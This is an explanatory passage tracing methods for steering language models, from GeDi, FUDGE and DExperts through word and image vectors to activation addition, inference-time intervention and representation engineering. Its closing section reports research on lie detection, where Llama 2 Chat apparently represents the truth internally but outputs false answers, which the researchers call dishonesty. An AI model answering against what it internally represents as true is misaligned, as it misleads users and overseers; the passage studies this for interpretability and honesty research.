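Krause and colleagues recommended a much higher setting for detoxification, $\omega=30$. In the example, that would give "great" nearly all the probability. In real text, the class probabilities of most candidate tokens are much closer together, and a large exponent magnifies small differences. At $\omega=30$, a token at 0.52 gains a factor of about 3.2 over one at 0.50.

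GeDi also removes some tokens outright. It ranks candidates by class probability and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It also keeps any other token whose class probability reaches a second threshold. With the detoxification settings, the two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, and only "great" would remain in the example.

An ordinary model with control codes makes a poor guide, because it is trained to predict text and may barely distinguish between the two codes. Krause and colleagues therefore trained the guide both to predict the next token and to classify whole texts using Bayes' rule. A guide trained on only four news topics could then steer text towards new topics, given just a keyword as the code. This eased the main limitation of CTRL, which had trouble with codes absent from its training data.

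### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

Yang and Klein started from the same application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},a)\propto P(a\mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

This is GeDi's formula with $\omega=1$. Yang and Klein noted that a user could strengthen the control by scaling the predictor's output, but they chose not to because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. FUDGE differs from GeDi mainly in how it estimates the class probability. It uses a small separate network to predict, from the beginning of a text, whether the finished text will have attribute $a$. Yang and Klein trained this network on every prefix of each complete text, labelled by whether the whole text had the attribute. The network has to score each candidate token separately, so FUDGE considers only the main model's 200 most likely tokens.

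If several attributes are roughly independent, a user can combine them by adding the logarithms of their predicted probabilities to the main model's logits. For couplets, Yang and Klein added one term each for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

They also repeated PPLM's topic test. Human judges found 74% of FUDGE's passages on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly more fluent. FUDGE generated all 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. Yang and Klein ran PPLM without its ranking step, so this is a fair test of changing activations against changing output probabilities. Simple weighted decoding again did badly, often just repeating the word list, so its poor performance in 2019 is weak evidence about output control in general.

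### DExperts: subtracting an anti-expert

Liu and colleagues dropped the classifier. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the wanted attribute, the "expert", and another on text with the unwanted one, the "anti-expert". At each position, the program runs both beside the main model and adds the difference between their logits to the main model's:

$$\tilde z=z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

Here $z$ holds the main model's logits, $z^+$ the expert's and $z^-$ the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels such constants. The formula therefore amounts to multiplying each token's probability by a ratio:

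$$\tilde P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the film example, if the earlier text favours neither class, GeDi's class probability of 0.9 for "great" means that the word is nine times as likely under the positive code as under the negative one. The ratio is 1 for "fine" and one ninth for "awful". With the same ratios and $\alpha=1$, DExperts changes the original probabilities of the three words from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01.

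This pushes much harder than GeDi does at $\omega=1$. For a ratio $r$, GeDi multiplies by $\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^\omega$, which can never exceed 1, while DExperts multiplies by $r^\alpha$, which has no upper limit. Both methods suppress tokens that are more likely on the unwanted side. But with both exponents set to 1, raising $r$ from 9 to 99 raises GeDi's factor only from 0.9 to 0.99, while DExperts' factor rises from 9 to 99. To avoid promoting nonsense, DExperts first discards tokens that are unlikely under the main model.

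### Toxicity and speed compared with PPLM

Krause and colleagues reported that GeDi made GPT-2-XL significantly less toxic without hurting linguistic quality, but they did not include PPLM in that test. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by giving GPT-2 Large harmless openings from web text, generating 25 continuations of each, and counting how often Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, rated at least one as toxic.

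| Method | At least one toxic in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |

GeDi cut toxicity by more than half in about a ninetieth of PPLM's running time, but its perplexity was nearly twice PPLM's. DExperts had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than GeDi.

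This comparison comes from the DExperts paper itself, so it calls for some caution. PPLM was so slow that the paper tuned its settings on only twenty prompts and tested it on a tenth of the openings. DExperts was also trained on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, so that classifier's scores may be biased in its favour. However, human raters also found DExperts less toxic than PPLM and GeDi. At least on harmless openings, tuning alone probably doesn't explain the wide gap between PPLM and the other two.

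DExperts didn't need much data or full access to the main model. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning brought toxicity down to GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered the smallest GPT-3 model through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. This reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

### What this work anticipated

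Before representation engineering, Krause and colleagues and Liu and colleagues already wanted to change how an existing model behaves without retraining it, and to let the user set the strength of the change. They had also worked out how to test for such changes, using a standard set of prompts, an automatic toxicity score, a measure of fluency and human judges. The 2024 revision of Turner and colleagues' paper also tests activation addition on toxicity and sentiment.

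The most specific precedent is the contrast between wanted and unwanted examples, which representation engineers often use to cancel out whatever the two kinds of text have in common. Liu and colleagues gave the same reason for training both their non-toxic expert and their toxic anti-expert on online comments. They wanted the difference between the two models to reflect toxicity more than the comments' style.

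They also tested the method without the positive half of the contrast, using the main model in place of the expert. This worked fairly well for toxicity but badly for sentiment. The full method made 36.4% of continuations positive on openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, compared with only 4.4% for the anti-expert alone. Steering away from negative text evidently isn't enough to produce positive text, a result that anyone building a steering vector in 2023 could have used.

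None of these papers claims anything about how the main model represents toxicity or sentiment. GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts would work just as well if the main model had no internal direction for either, since the information about these attributes comes from a second model or a separate predictor. The FUDGE and DExperts papers count it as an advantage that their methods need only the main model's outputs.

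To get from DExperts to activation addition, a reader would therefore have needed at least the further idea that subtracting activations at a middle layer of a single frozen network gives a vector that steers the same network. Experiments on logits can't establish whether such a vector leaves the text coherent, because that depends on the network's internals. Activation addition also needs only two prompts, instead of the two fine-tuned models that DExperts needs.

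### Later methods built on logit contrasts

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used the subtraction to improve text in general. They took a large model and a small one from the same family, and looked for text that maximised the difference

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(x)-\log p_{\text{small}}(x)$$

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so the difference penalises both faults. Used alone, the difference also rewards nonsense. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, the highest-scoring continuation was "NetMessage", to which the large model gave a probability of three in a billion and the small model an even lower one. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens that the large model rated at least a tenth as probable as its most likely token. Human judges preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus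 sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most likely tokens.

The logit method most like activation addition appeared in June 2023, a month after Turner and co-workers' first post. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrowed a technique from image generation and ran one model with two prompts, a wanted one $c$ and an unwanted or empty one $\bar c$:

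$$\log\hat P(x_t)=\log P(x_t\mid\bar c)+\gamma\,\bigl(\log P(x_t\mid c)-\log P(x_t\mid\bar c)\bigr)$$

This is the DExperts formula with a single model in all three roles. The model serves as both main model and anti-expert when given the unwanted prompt, and as expert when given the wanted one. It needs no fine-tuning. In one experiment, the unwanted prompt was a chatbot's default instruction to write "an appropriate response", and the wanted prompt asked for a specific kind of response, such as a sad one. At $\gamma=3$, people judged that the guided text followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed just as relevant to the user's question.

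Activation addition also subtracts one prompt from another, but it does so once, in the hidden states, whereas this method does so in the logits at every token. Sanchez and colleagues chose to intervene in the logits partly because that "avoids network editing". They described the logits as a latent space, since a linear map connects them to the last hidden layer.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the DExperts formula, with $\alpha=1$, to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the anti-expert was the raw 7-billion model, and the main model was the raw 70-billion one. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the raw 70-billion model and its own chat version, though the figure varied a lot by task and was only about half on arithmetic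 word problems. Toxic continuations fell from 67.4% to zero, and the steered model was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the real chat model. With an expert trained on code, the steered 70-billion model solved 50.6% of a set of data-science problems, while the 7-billion expert alone solved 53.6%.

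## Vectors and directions in hidden states before 2023

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts did not require knowing how the main model represents sentiment or toxicity. Some other researchers, who were studying how networks represent such concepts, found that a concept often corresponds to a direction. Moving a vector in that direction adds the concept, and moving it in the opposite direction removes it. They showed this first for single words, then for pictures, and later for sentences inside a language model.

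### Arithmetic with word vectors

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks at Google to predict words from their neighbours, and kept the vector that the network had learned for each word. These vectors can solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", a program computes

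$$x = v_{\text{biggest}}-v_{\text{big}}+v_{\text{small}}$$

and looks for the word whose vector points most nearly the same way as $x$. If all goes well, the answer is "smallest". The best-known example, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", comes from an earlier paper that Mikolov and colleagues cite.

They tested the method on 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar. Of four kinds of network trained on the same text, the one that did best on meaning correctly answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. They accepted only the exact word, so synonyms counted as mistakes, but they also excluded the question's three words from the search. Otherwise, the search would have returned "small" whenever the sum had barely moved away from it. The scores therefore show that the difference between two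 word vectors points in roughly the right direction, not that adding it gives the exact vector of the answer.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used such a direction to change the vectors. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors trained on Google News, in which "nurse" lay closer to "she" and "philosopher" to "he". A single pair of words makes a poor measure of gender, since "man" can also be an exclamation and "grandfather" a verb. They therefore took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They called it $g$, scaled it to length one, and removed it from every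 word that ought to be neutral:

$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The term $(w\cdot g)\,g$ is the part of $w$ along the gender direction. Words gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep it. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that Schmidt had independently found the bias and proposed a simpler way to remove it.

This procedure already has the main parts of a 2023 steering method: contrasting pairs, a direction computed from their differences, and an edit along that direction. But unlike a language model, a table of word vectors gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence and doesn't generate text. It was an open question whether such directions would also exist in a network that combines words into sentences.

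### Adding a smile

Image researchers took up the idea quickly. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained a network to compress photographs of faces into short vectors and to rebuild the faces from them. They cite the word analogies as their inspiration for what they tried next. The photographs came with labels such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs", which the network had not seen in training. For each label, they averaged the vectors $z$ of the faces that had the attribute and subtracted the average for the faces that lacked it:

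$$v_{\text{attribute}}=\bar z_{\text{with}}-\bar z_{\text{without}}$$

Larsen and colleagues computed their vectors by difference in means, which later became a standard recipe for steering vectors in language models. When they added the vector for bangs to the encoding of a face and rebuilt the picture, the person had bangs in the right colour and texture. They warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, and their own vector for "male" often added a moustache too.

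*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) describes an online service that used a smile vector to add smiles to pictures or remove them. White noticed that removing a smile also made the face look more male. This happened because women smiled in about 53% of their photographs and men in about 40%, so the average smiling face was more female than the average unsmiling one. White repeated some of the photographs until smiles were equally common among men and women, then recomputed the averages, which removed the side effect.

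White's other remedy was to create the contrast artificially. Labellers had tended to call dark photographs blurry, so a vector meant to sharpen pictures also brightened them. White used a filter to blur copies of a set of photographs, then took the difference between the averages of the blurred and sharp sets. Because each blurred picture had a sharp original, everything except the blur cancelled out. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest serve the same purpose in a language model.

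White also used the smile vector to detect smiles, taking its dot product with the code for a new face and treating a high score as a smile. This was right for 87% of faces in one network, compared with 92% for the best purpose-built classifier tested, but for only 68% in another. White was therefore using the same vector in 2016 for both reading and control, the two halves of representation engineering.

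Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, showed that the arithmetic does not require a network trained to generate pictures, as Larsen's and White's were. They took VGG-19, a widely used network that sorts photographs into categories of object, and left its weights unchanged. They argued that because such a network ends in a linear classifier, its late layers must arrange pictures so that a flat boundary separates the classes. Moving a picture's activations in a straight line should then carry it across the boundary.

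"Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes" edited faces by shifting their activations $\phi(x)$ in three layers of VGG-19. For each face, it took the hundred most similar faces with the desired attribute and the hundred most similar without it, and computed the difference between their mean activations, $w$. It then moved the face's activations to $\phi(x)+\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. VGG-19 doesn't generate images, so the method used gradient descent to find an image whose activations matched the new values. In a blind test with 136 people and 38 faces, the judges preferred the results to those of a network trained for the task by 12 to 1. The ratio was about 21 to 1 for smiles but under 5 to 1 for making a face older.

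By the end of 2016, there was good evidence that averaging a frozen network's activations and subtracting one average from another could yield a vector for a human concept. Turning the changed activations back into a picture took a computationally intensive search. A language model doesn't need this search because its remaining layers turn changed activations into words.

### Changing the activations of language networks

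In an early result, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that a single unit in a language model tracked sentiment. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, at OpenAI to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. An LSTM carries a running summary of the text, its hidden state, and updates it at each step instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. This one had 4,096 units. With a simple threshold on the sentiment unit, the researchers classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

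Radford and colleagues then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated text, without retraining the model or prompting it about sentiment. At 1, the model generated reviews praising hammocks and trousers, and at −1, it generated reviews complaining about blank packages and broken products. This is thin evidence of control, because the paper prints ten samples and doesn't report how often the method worked. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, which Radford and colleagues thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

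They also didn't know why the model had represented sentiment in a single unit. One explanation they suggested was that an LSTM updates its units one by one, which may encourage it to give a concept its own unit. If that is right, there is less reason to expect such units in a transformer's residual stream, and a researcher would have to look for a direction spread over many units.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, came closer to the method that PPLM used a year later. They studied how an LSTM language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural when other nouns come between it and the verb. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the verb's number from the model's activations. A probe on the upper layer's hidden state was correct 90% of the time on sentences that the model got right, and 62% of the time on sentences that the model got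 wrong. In the sentences it got wrong, the information about number was often already faulty at the subject, long before the verb.

So they tried to repair it there. They stopped the model just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and computed the gradient of the error $E$ with respect to the activations $h$. They took one small step against the error and let the model carry on:

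$$h\leftarrow h-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h},\qquad \eta=0.5$$

One test sentence began "An official estimate issued in 2003". The unaltered model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" as the next word, but after the correction "suggests" was clearly more probable. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect very large, but the rise on ordinary sentences amounts to only three more correct answers out of 41. The gain of 18 correct answers on the 369 nonsense sentences is better evidence.

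The method needs the right answer in advance, so it couldn't have served as a grammar checker, but it shows that the model uses the information that the probe reads. If the probe had picked up on an irrelevant pattern, pushing the activations along its gradient would not have changed the verb. The method works like a small version of PPLM. A classifier reads the hidden states, its gradient with respect to the activations determines how to change them, and the frozen model continues from the altered values. PPLM repeats these steps for every token to control topic or sentiment. Giulianelli and colleagues wrote of a path from "merely analysing" black-box models to "actively influencing" them.

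In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons without using labels, on the premise that separately trained networks learn similar properties. Many of the neurons they found captured common linguistic phenomena, and they could alter translations in predictable ways by changing the activations of individual neurons.

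Later work on transformers used interventions mainly to find causes. In 2020, Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given part of a system. They gave GPT-2 an opening such as "The nurse said that", set chosen neurons to the values they would have had if the opening had mentioned a man, and measured the change in the probability of "she" relative to "he". In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing. They removed a property such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. To remove the property, they repeatedly projected out the directions that revealed it, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected out gender. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how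 much BERT relied on it. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore not be the best one for changing it, which matters when building a steering vector from a probe.

### One vector for one sentence, 2019

In the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), Nishant Subramani recalls that in 2018 researchers already used language models as general-purpose encoders, which turn text into useful vectors. Subramani and two colleagues at New York University, whose work gave steering vectors their name, originally wanted to know whether a model could also work as a general-purpose decoder, which would turn a vector into any desired text. A small encoder could then supply the vector for each task, such as translation or summarising, and one frozen model would generate all the text.

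They put off building such an encoder and asked first whether suitable vectors exist. Subramani and colleagues trained LSTM language models on 50 million sentences of news, froze them, and added the same vector $z$ to the hidden state at every step:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1}+z,\;x_t)$$

Here $f$ is the network's update rule and $x_t$ is the current token. For each target sentence, they searched for the $z$ that made the sentence most probable. They then gave the model only $z$ and compared its output with the target.

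The largest model had an exact-match score of 99.0% when $z$ had 4,096 numbers, as many as the model's whole state. With $z$ again as large as the state, the medium model scored 87.0% and the small one 64.5%. Making $z$ larger than the state did not improve the largest model's score. Results were similar on sentences from TED talks, which are unlike news.

Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, failed almost completely to find the vectors, so Subramani and colleagues had to use an older method, running up to 10,000 iterations per sentence. In the retrospective, Subramani blames the work's limited uptake on this slow search.

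The vector might draw on the model's knowledge of English, or it might simply store the sentence. To find out, Subramani and colleagues tried random strings of tokens, for which a language model's knowledge is no help. The 2019 paper reports that recovery fell quickly beyond 25 tokens, and the retrospective puts the limit of nearly perfect recovery at 28. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, a random string of 28 contains about 400 bits of information, which 4,096 numbers can easily hold. The model recovered real sentences more reliably than random strings of the same length, so its knowledge does help. But for a short sentence, successful recovery is weak evidence of anything beyond storage.

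### Steering vectors in GPT-2, 2022

Subramani says the next project began two months before GPT-3 appeared, in about March 2020, which explains why it used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The 2022 paper defines a steering vector strictly, as a vector that makes the model produce one given sentence exactly.

The transformer made the vector easier to find. The Adam optimizer now worked, taking at most 500 steps per sentence, and the vector needed only 768 numbers. Subramani and colleagues tested 256 sentences of up to 128 words and tried adding the vector at different points in the network. They scored the results with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share and gives 100 for a perfect copy.

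| Where the vector goes in | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Every layer | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output scores | 6.7 | – |

A single addition to the first token's activations in layer 6 is enough to determine a whole sentence because it also changes that token's keys and values in the layers above, which every later token can attend to. PPLM also steers through attention, but it changes the stored keys and values directly.

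The vector fails at the output because it gives each word the same bonus or penalty at every position. It can make "taste" likelier throughout, but it can't favor "taste" only in second place and "excellent" only in fourth. DExperts also adjusts outputs, but it recomputes its adjustment for every token, so it doesn't have this limitation. The fixed vector's failure therefore doesn't imply a weakness in methods such as DExperts, although Subramani and colleagues suggest that it may point to one and that such methods might do better if they changed hidden states instead of outputs.

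Other tests suggest that the vectors are more than arbitrary codes. Subramani and colleagues ran the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and all eight runs succeeded for 63 of the sentences. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average also reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. Sentences with similar meanings tended to have similar vectors. The rank correlation between vector similarity and human ratings of sentence similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.26 for averages of GPT-2's ordinary final hidden states and 0.77 for a model trained to compare sentences.

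### From recovering a sentence to steering a concept

Recovering a sentence isn't yet useful control, because the user must already have the sentence. By the paper's estimate, the vector also takes up more space than the text, at 1,536 bytes compared with about 900 for a sentence of 128 words. And a vector for "the taste is excellent!" can exist without there being a direction for praise. A lookup table could also assign a vector to every sentence, but adding the same offset to two of its entries would have no consistent effect on their meaning.

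To show that a concept has a direction, one needs a vector that comes from some sentences and changes others in the intended way, while leaving the rest of their content alone. The 2022 paper's sentiment experiment is a test of this kind. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, searched for the steering vector of each, and averaged the two groups. They then took a new sentence, found its steering vector, and added a multiple of the difference between the averages:

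$$\hat z = z_{\text{sentence}}+\lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{pos}}-\bar z_{\text{neg}})$$

"The desserts were very bland" stayed unchanged with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 1 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Reversing the sign turned praise into complaint, but with more errors. "The taste is excellent!" first became repetitive text about bitter taste, and became "the taste is unpleasant" only at $\lambda=2$. In other cases the output lost the content along with the sentiment. For example, a remark about finding good local spots when travelling became "it was always going to be a long time". Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that high values of $\lambda$ often hurt fluency, and that turning complaints into praise worked better than the reverse.

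They measured success with an automatic sentiment classifier and the overlap between the old and new sentences, without human judges. The method did about as well as several networks that other researchers had trained to separate style from content, and it stayed competitive with as few as ten examples of each sentiment. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, though on a different test set. Still, the experiment showed, as the recovery tests could not, that the same offset worked on many sentences that weren't used to compute it.

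Subramani and colleagues used the same formula for the offset as Larsen and colleagues had used for faces, but they obtained the vectors differently. Larsen, White and Upchurch each ran their examples through a network and averaged the resulting vectors. Subramani and colleagues averaged the results of 200 separate searches by gradient descent, and needed another search for every sentence they wanted to change. All their sentiment results come from editing existing sentences, starting from the steering vector of each complete sentence, so they don't show how the offset alone would affect text that GPT-2 was generating freely.

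The retrospective describes the 2022 method as adding $\lambda(z_{\text{pos}}-z_{\text{neg}})$ at inference time. This formula omits the sentence's own vector, which makes the method look more like the ones that came after it. The meaning of "steering vector" has also moved closer to those later methods. By the 2022 definition, the offset for sentiment isn't a steering vector, because it doesn't reproduce any particular sentence. As Subramani notes, people now commonly use the term for a vector that steers towards a concept.

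### The claim to be first

Subramani writes of the sentiment experiment, "For the first time, we show that concept steering at inference-time is possible." Taken literally, this is wrong, because PPLM had already steered GPT-2 towards topics and sentiments in December 2019, a few months before the 2022 project began and more than two years before the sentiment result appeared. Subramani's retrospective doesn't mention PPLM, although the 2022 paper cited it.

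In 2017, before PPLM, Radford and colleagues made a model write positive or negative reviews using a fixed setting that needed no gradients during generation. In that respect, their method is closer to a modern steering vector than PPLM is, although their evidence was a handful of samples from a model that wrote only reviews.

Among these experiments, the one from 2022 is the first to change sentiment with a difference in means inside an ordinary pretrained language model. It uses the same offset for every sentence, whereas PPLM computes a new change for every token. A difference in means can also find a direction spread over all 768 dimensions, while Radford and colleagues relied on a single unit that happened to track sentiment. Others had used offset vectors to move sentences between styles by 2020, but they did so in autoencoders, which they had trained to compress and rebuild text.

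## The steering methods of 2023: activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering

Subramani and colleagues ran 200 searches by gradient descent to get a single offset for sentiment. Four methods from 2023 needed far less computation because they derived their directions from the activations a model produces as it reads ordinary text. The researchers who developed these methods also wanted to use the directions to find out what a model represents and whether it is lying, and to control traits that could make a powerful AI system dangerous.

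### From a maze to GPT-2

Activation addition began with an image-processing network rather than a language model. Early in 2023, Alex Turner and co-workers studied a small network, with 3.7 million parameters, that had learned to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They ran it on the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the mouse behaved more or less as if the cheese weren't there. Adding it had little effect. They made a second vector from mazes with and without a path to the top-right corner. Adding this one drew the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it had little effect. Both vectors also worked in mazes other than the ones they came from.

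Turner's team was testing shard theory, the conjecture that a trained agent has several goals, each of which becomes active in certain situations. If that is right, the agent's activations should contain information about which goal is active, and changing them should change the active goal without retraining. This kind of intervention is similar to PPLM's, which was derived from Bayes' rule and a classifier.

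### "Love" minus "Hate"

In May 2023 the team applied the same subtraction to GPT-2-XL. In their best-known example, the unmodified model continues the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The example appears in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, the retitled 2024 revision of Turner and colleagues' paper.

To steer the model, they chose a pair of contrasting prompts, "Love" and "Hate", ran GPT-2-XL on each, and recorded the residual stream just before layer 6. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens, so they padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. They then lined up both recordings with the start of the user's prompt:

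| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added, times 5 | start marker | Love | space | – | – |
| Subtracted, times 5 | start marker | H | ate | – | – |

Just before layer 6, the program changes the stream $h_i$ at each position $i$ that the pair covers:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+5\,\bigl(h_i^{\text{Love}}-h_i^{\text{Hate}}\bigr)$$

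The two recordings are identical at position 0, because activations there can't depend on later tokens, so nothing changes at that position. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model continues the prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The program changes the activations only at "I" and "hate". The model predicts the next word from the position of "because", which the change affects only through attention. This indirect effect helps. When the team instead added a wedding vector to the last tokens of "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party" and "ceremony", which are about weddings but make no sense there.

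The "Love" example flatters the method, since the team picked it from 30 samples. They picked most of their other examples from three.

### Failures and controls

Many vectors didn't work. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced text that wasn't very loving, even at a coefficient of 10. The team spent an hour trying to find a vector for speaking French and failed. The difference between "Je m'appelle" and "My name is" made GPT-2-XL write about an animal called an "appelle". The team also couldn't give the model a conditional instruction, such as to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the text angrier, but the same pair in lower case had little effect, though its vector was no smaller. The team couldn't explain why a vector for talking about weddings worked at a coefficient of 4 but made the text unreadable at 100, while the anger vector still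 gave readable text at 2,000.

"Activation Addition" included some of the controls that the PPLM paper lacked. At a coefficient of 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to, but its size alone did not explain its effect, because a random vector of the same size left the text coherent and did not make it angry. Two other results suggested that the method does more than add a word to the prompt. Adding the difference between the input embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 had almost no effect, so the layers between the input and layer 20 must contribute something. Prepending the word "weddings" to a text also made GPT-2-XL worse at predicting sentences about shipping, while adding the wedding vector at a suitable layer did not.

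Turner and colleagues later found that the wedding vector, applied at the best layer, got GPT-2-XL to mention weddings in more than 90% of texts, compared with about 2% without steering. Weddings were evidently an easy case, since single-word vectors for a range of other topics raised the share of relevant texts by only 5 to 20%, and the vector for art did worse.

In May 2023, the team claimed only to be the first to steer with vectors found without machine optimisation; Subramani and colleagues had found theirs by gradient descent. Optimisation may find any vector that happens to force the desired output, but if subtracting one set of activations from another produces a vector that works, the model's own activations must already have differed in a useful direction.

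### Inference-time intervention

A month later, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) described a similar method, which Turner and colleagues say was developed independently. Its one purpose is to make a model's answers more truthful.

The method works on attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, which run side by side and each bring in different information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues gave the model questions with true and false answers, recorded the output of every head, and trained a probe for each head to tell the true answers from the false ones. They kept only the heads whose probes did best. As the model writes, the program shifts the output $x$ of each chosen head:

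$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the truthful direction for that head, $\sigma$ measures how much the head's output normally varies along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

One obvious choice for $\theta$ is the direction that the probe learned. Shifting a head's output that way amounts to one gradient step towards "true", which is close to how Giulianelli and colleagues had corrected verbs in 2018. The other is the difference in means, the line from the average false answer to the average true one. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that the difference in means worked better, so the final method uses it as the direction and uses the probes to choose where to intervene.

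The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For Alpaca, a version of Meta's first Llama model trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this figure truthfulness, but it also takes into account whether the answers are informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by declining to comment on everything. Pushing harder along the truthful direction does make the answers less helpful, so the user has to find a strength that balances truthfulness and helpfulness.

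### Representation engineering: reading a concept

Zou and colleagues based their procedure for finding a concept in a language model on brain imaging, and named it linear artificial tomography (LAT). LAT feeds text to the model, records its internal activations, and looks for a pattern in them, much as a neuroscientist shows people pictures or sentences and looks for a pattern in their recorded brain activity.

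First, the experimenter puts each stimulus into a template that focuses the model on the concept. For truthfulness, the template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The program then records the activations at the last token, just before the model would state the amount. When Zou and colleagues left the template out of an experiment on happiness, accuracy dropped sharply.

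Lying is something a model does, so it needs a different template. One version instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a dishonest person. Both are followed by the same statement. The program records the activations at every token of the statement, since the model has to play the role throughout.

Finally, the program pairs up the recordings, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and scales each difference to the same length. It then reverses every second difference, because principal component analysis measures variation around the average and would discard whatever the differences had in common if they were all "honest minus dishonest". It runs the analysis on these differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for gender in word vectors, and keeps the first component as the "reading vector" $v$. To score a new text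 with activations $h$, it computes the dot product $h^\top v$. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because the analysis itself uses no labels, but they need some labels to decide which end of the direction means "true" and which layer to use. They also acknowledge that, with so few examples, some runs pick up a superficial feature of the stimuli instead of the concept.

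### Lie detection and its limits

The standard TruthfulQA test counts a model as right if it assigns the true answer a higher probability than any false one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 29.9%. When Zou and colleagues instead chose the answer with the highest LAT score, accuracy rose to 69.8%. They concluded that the model often represents the truth internally but outputs something else, and called this dishonesty.

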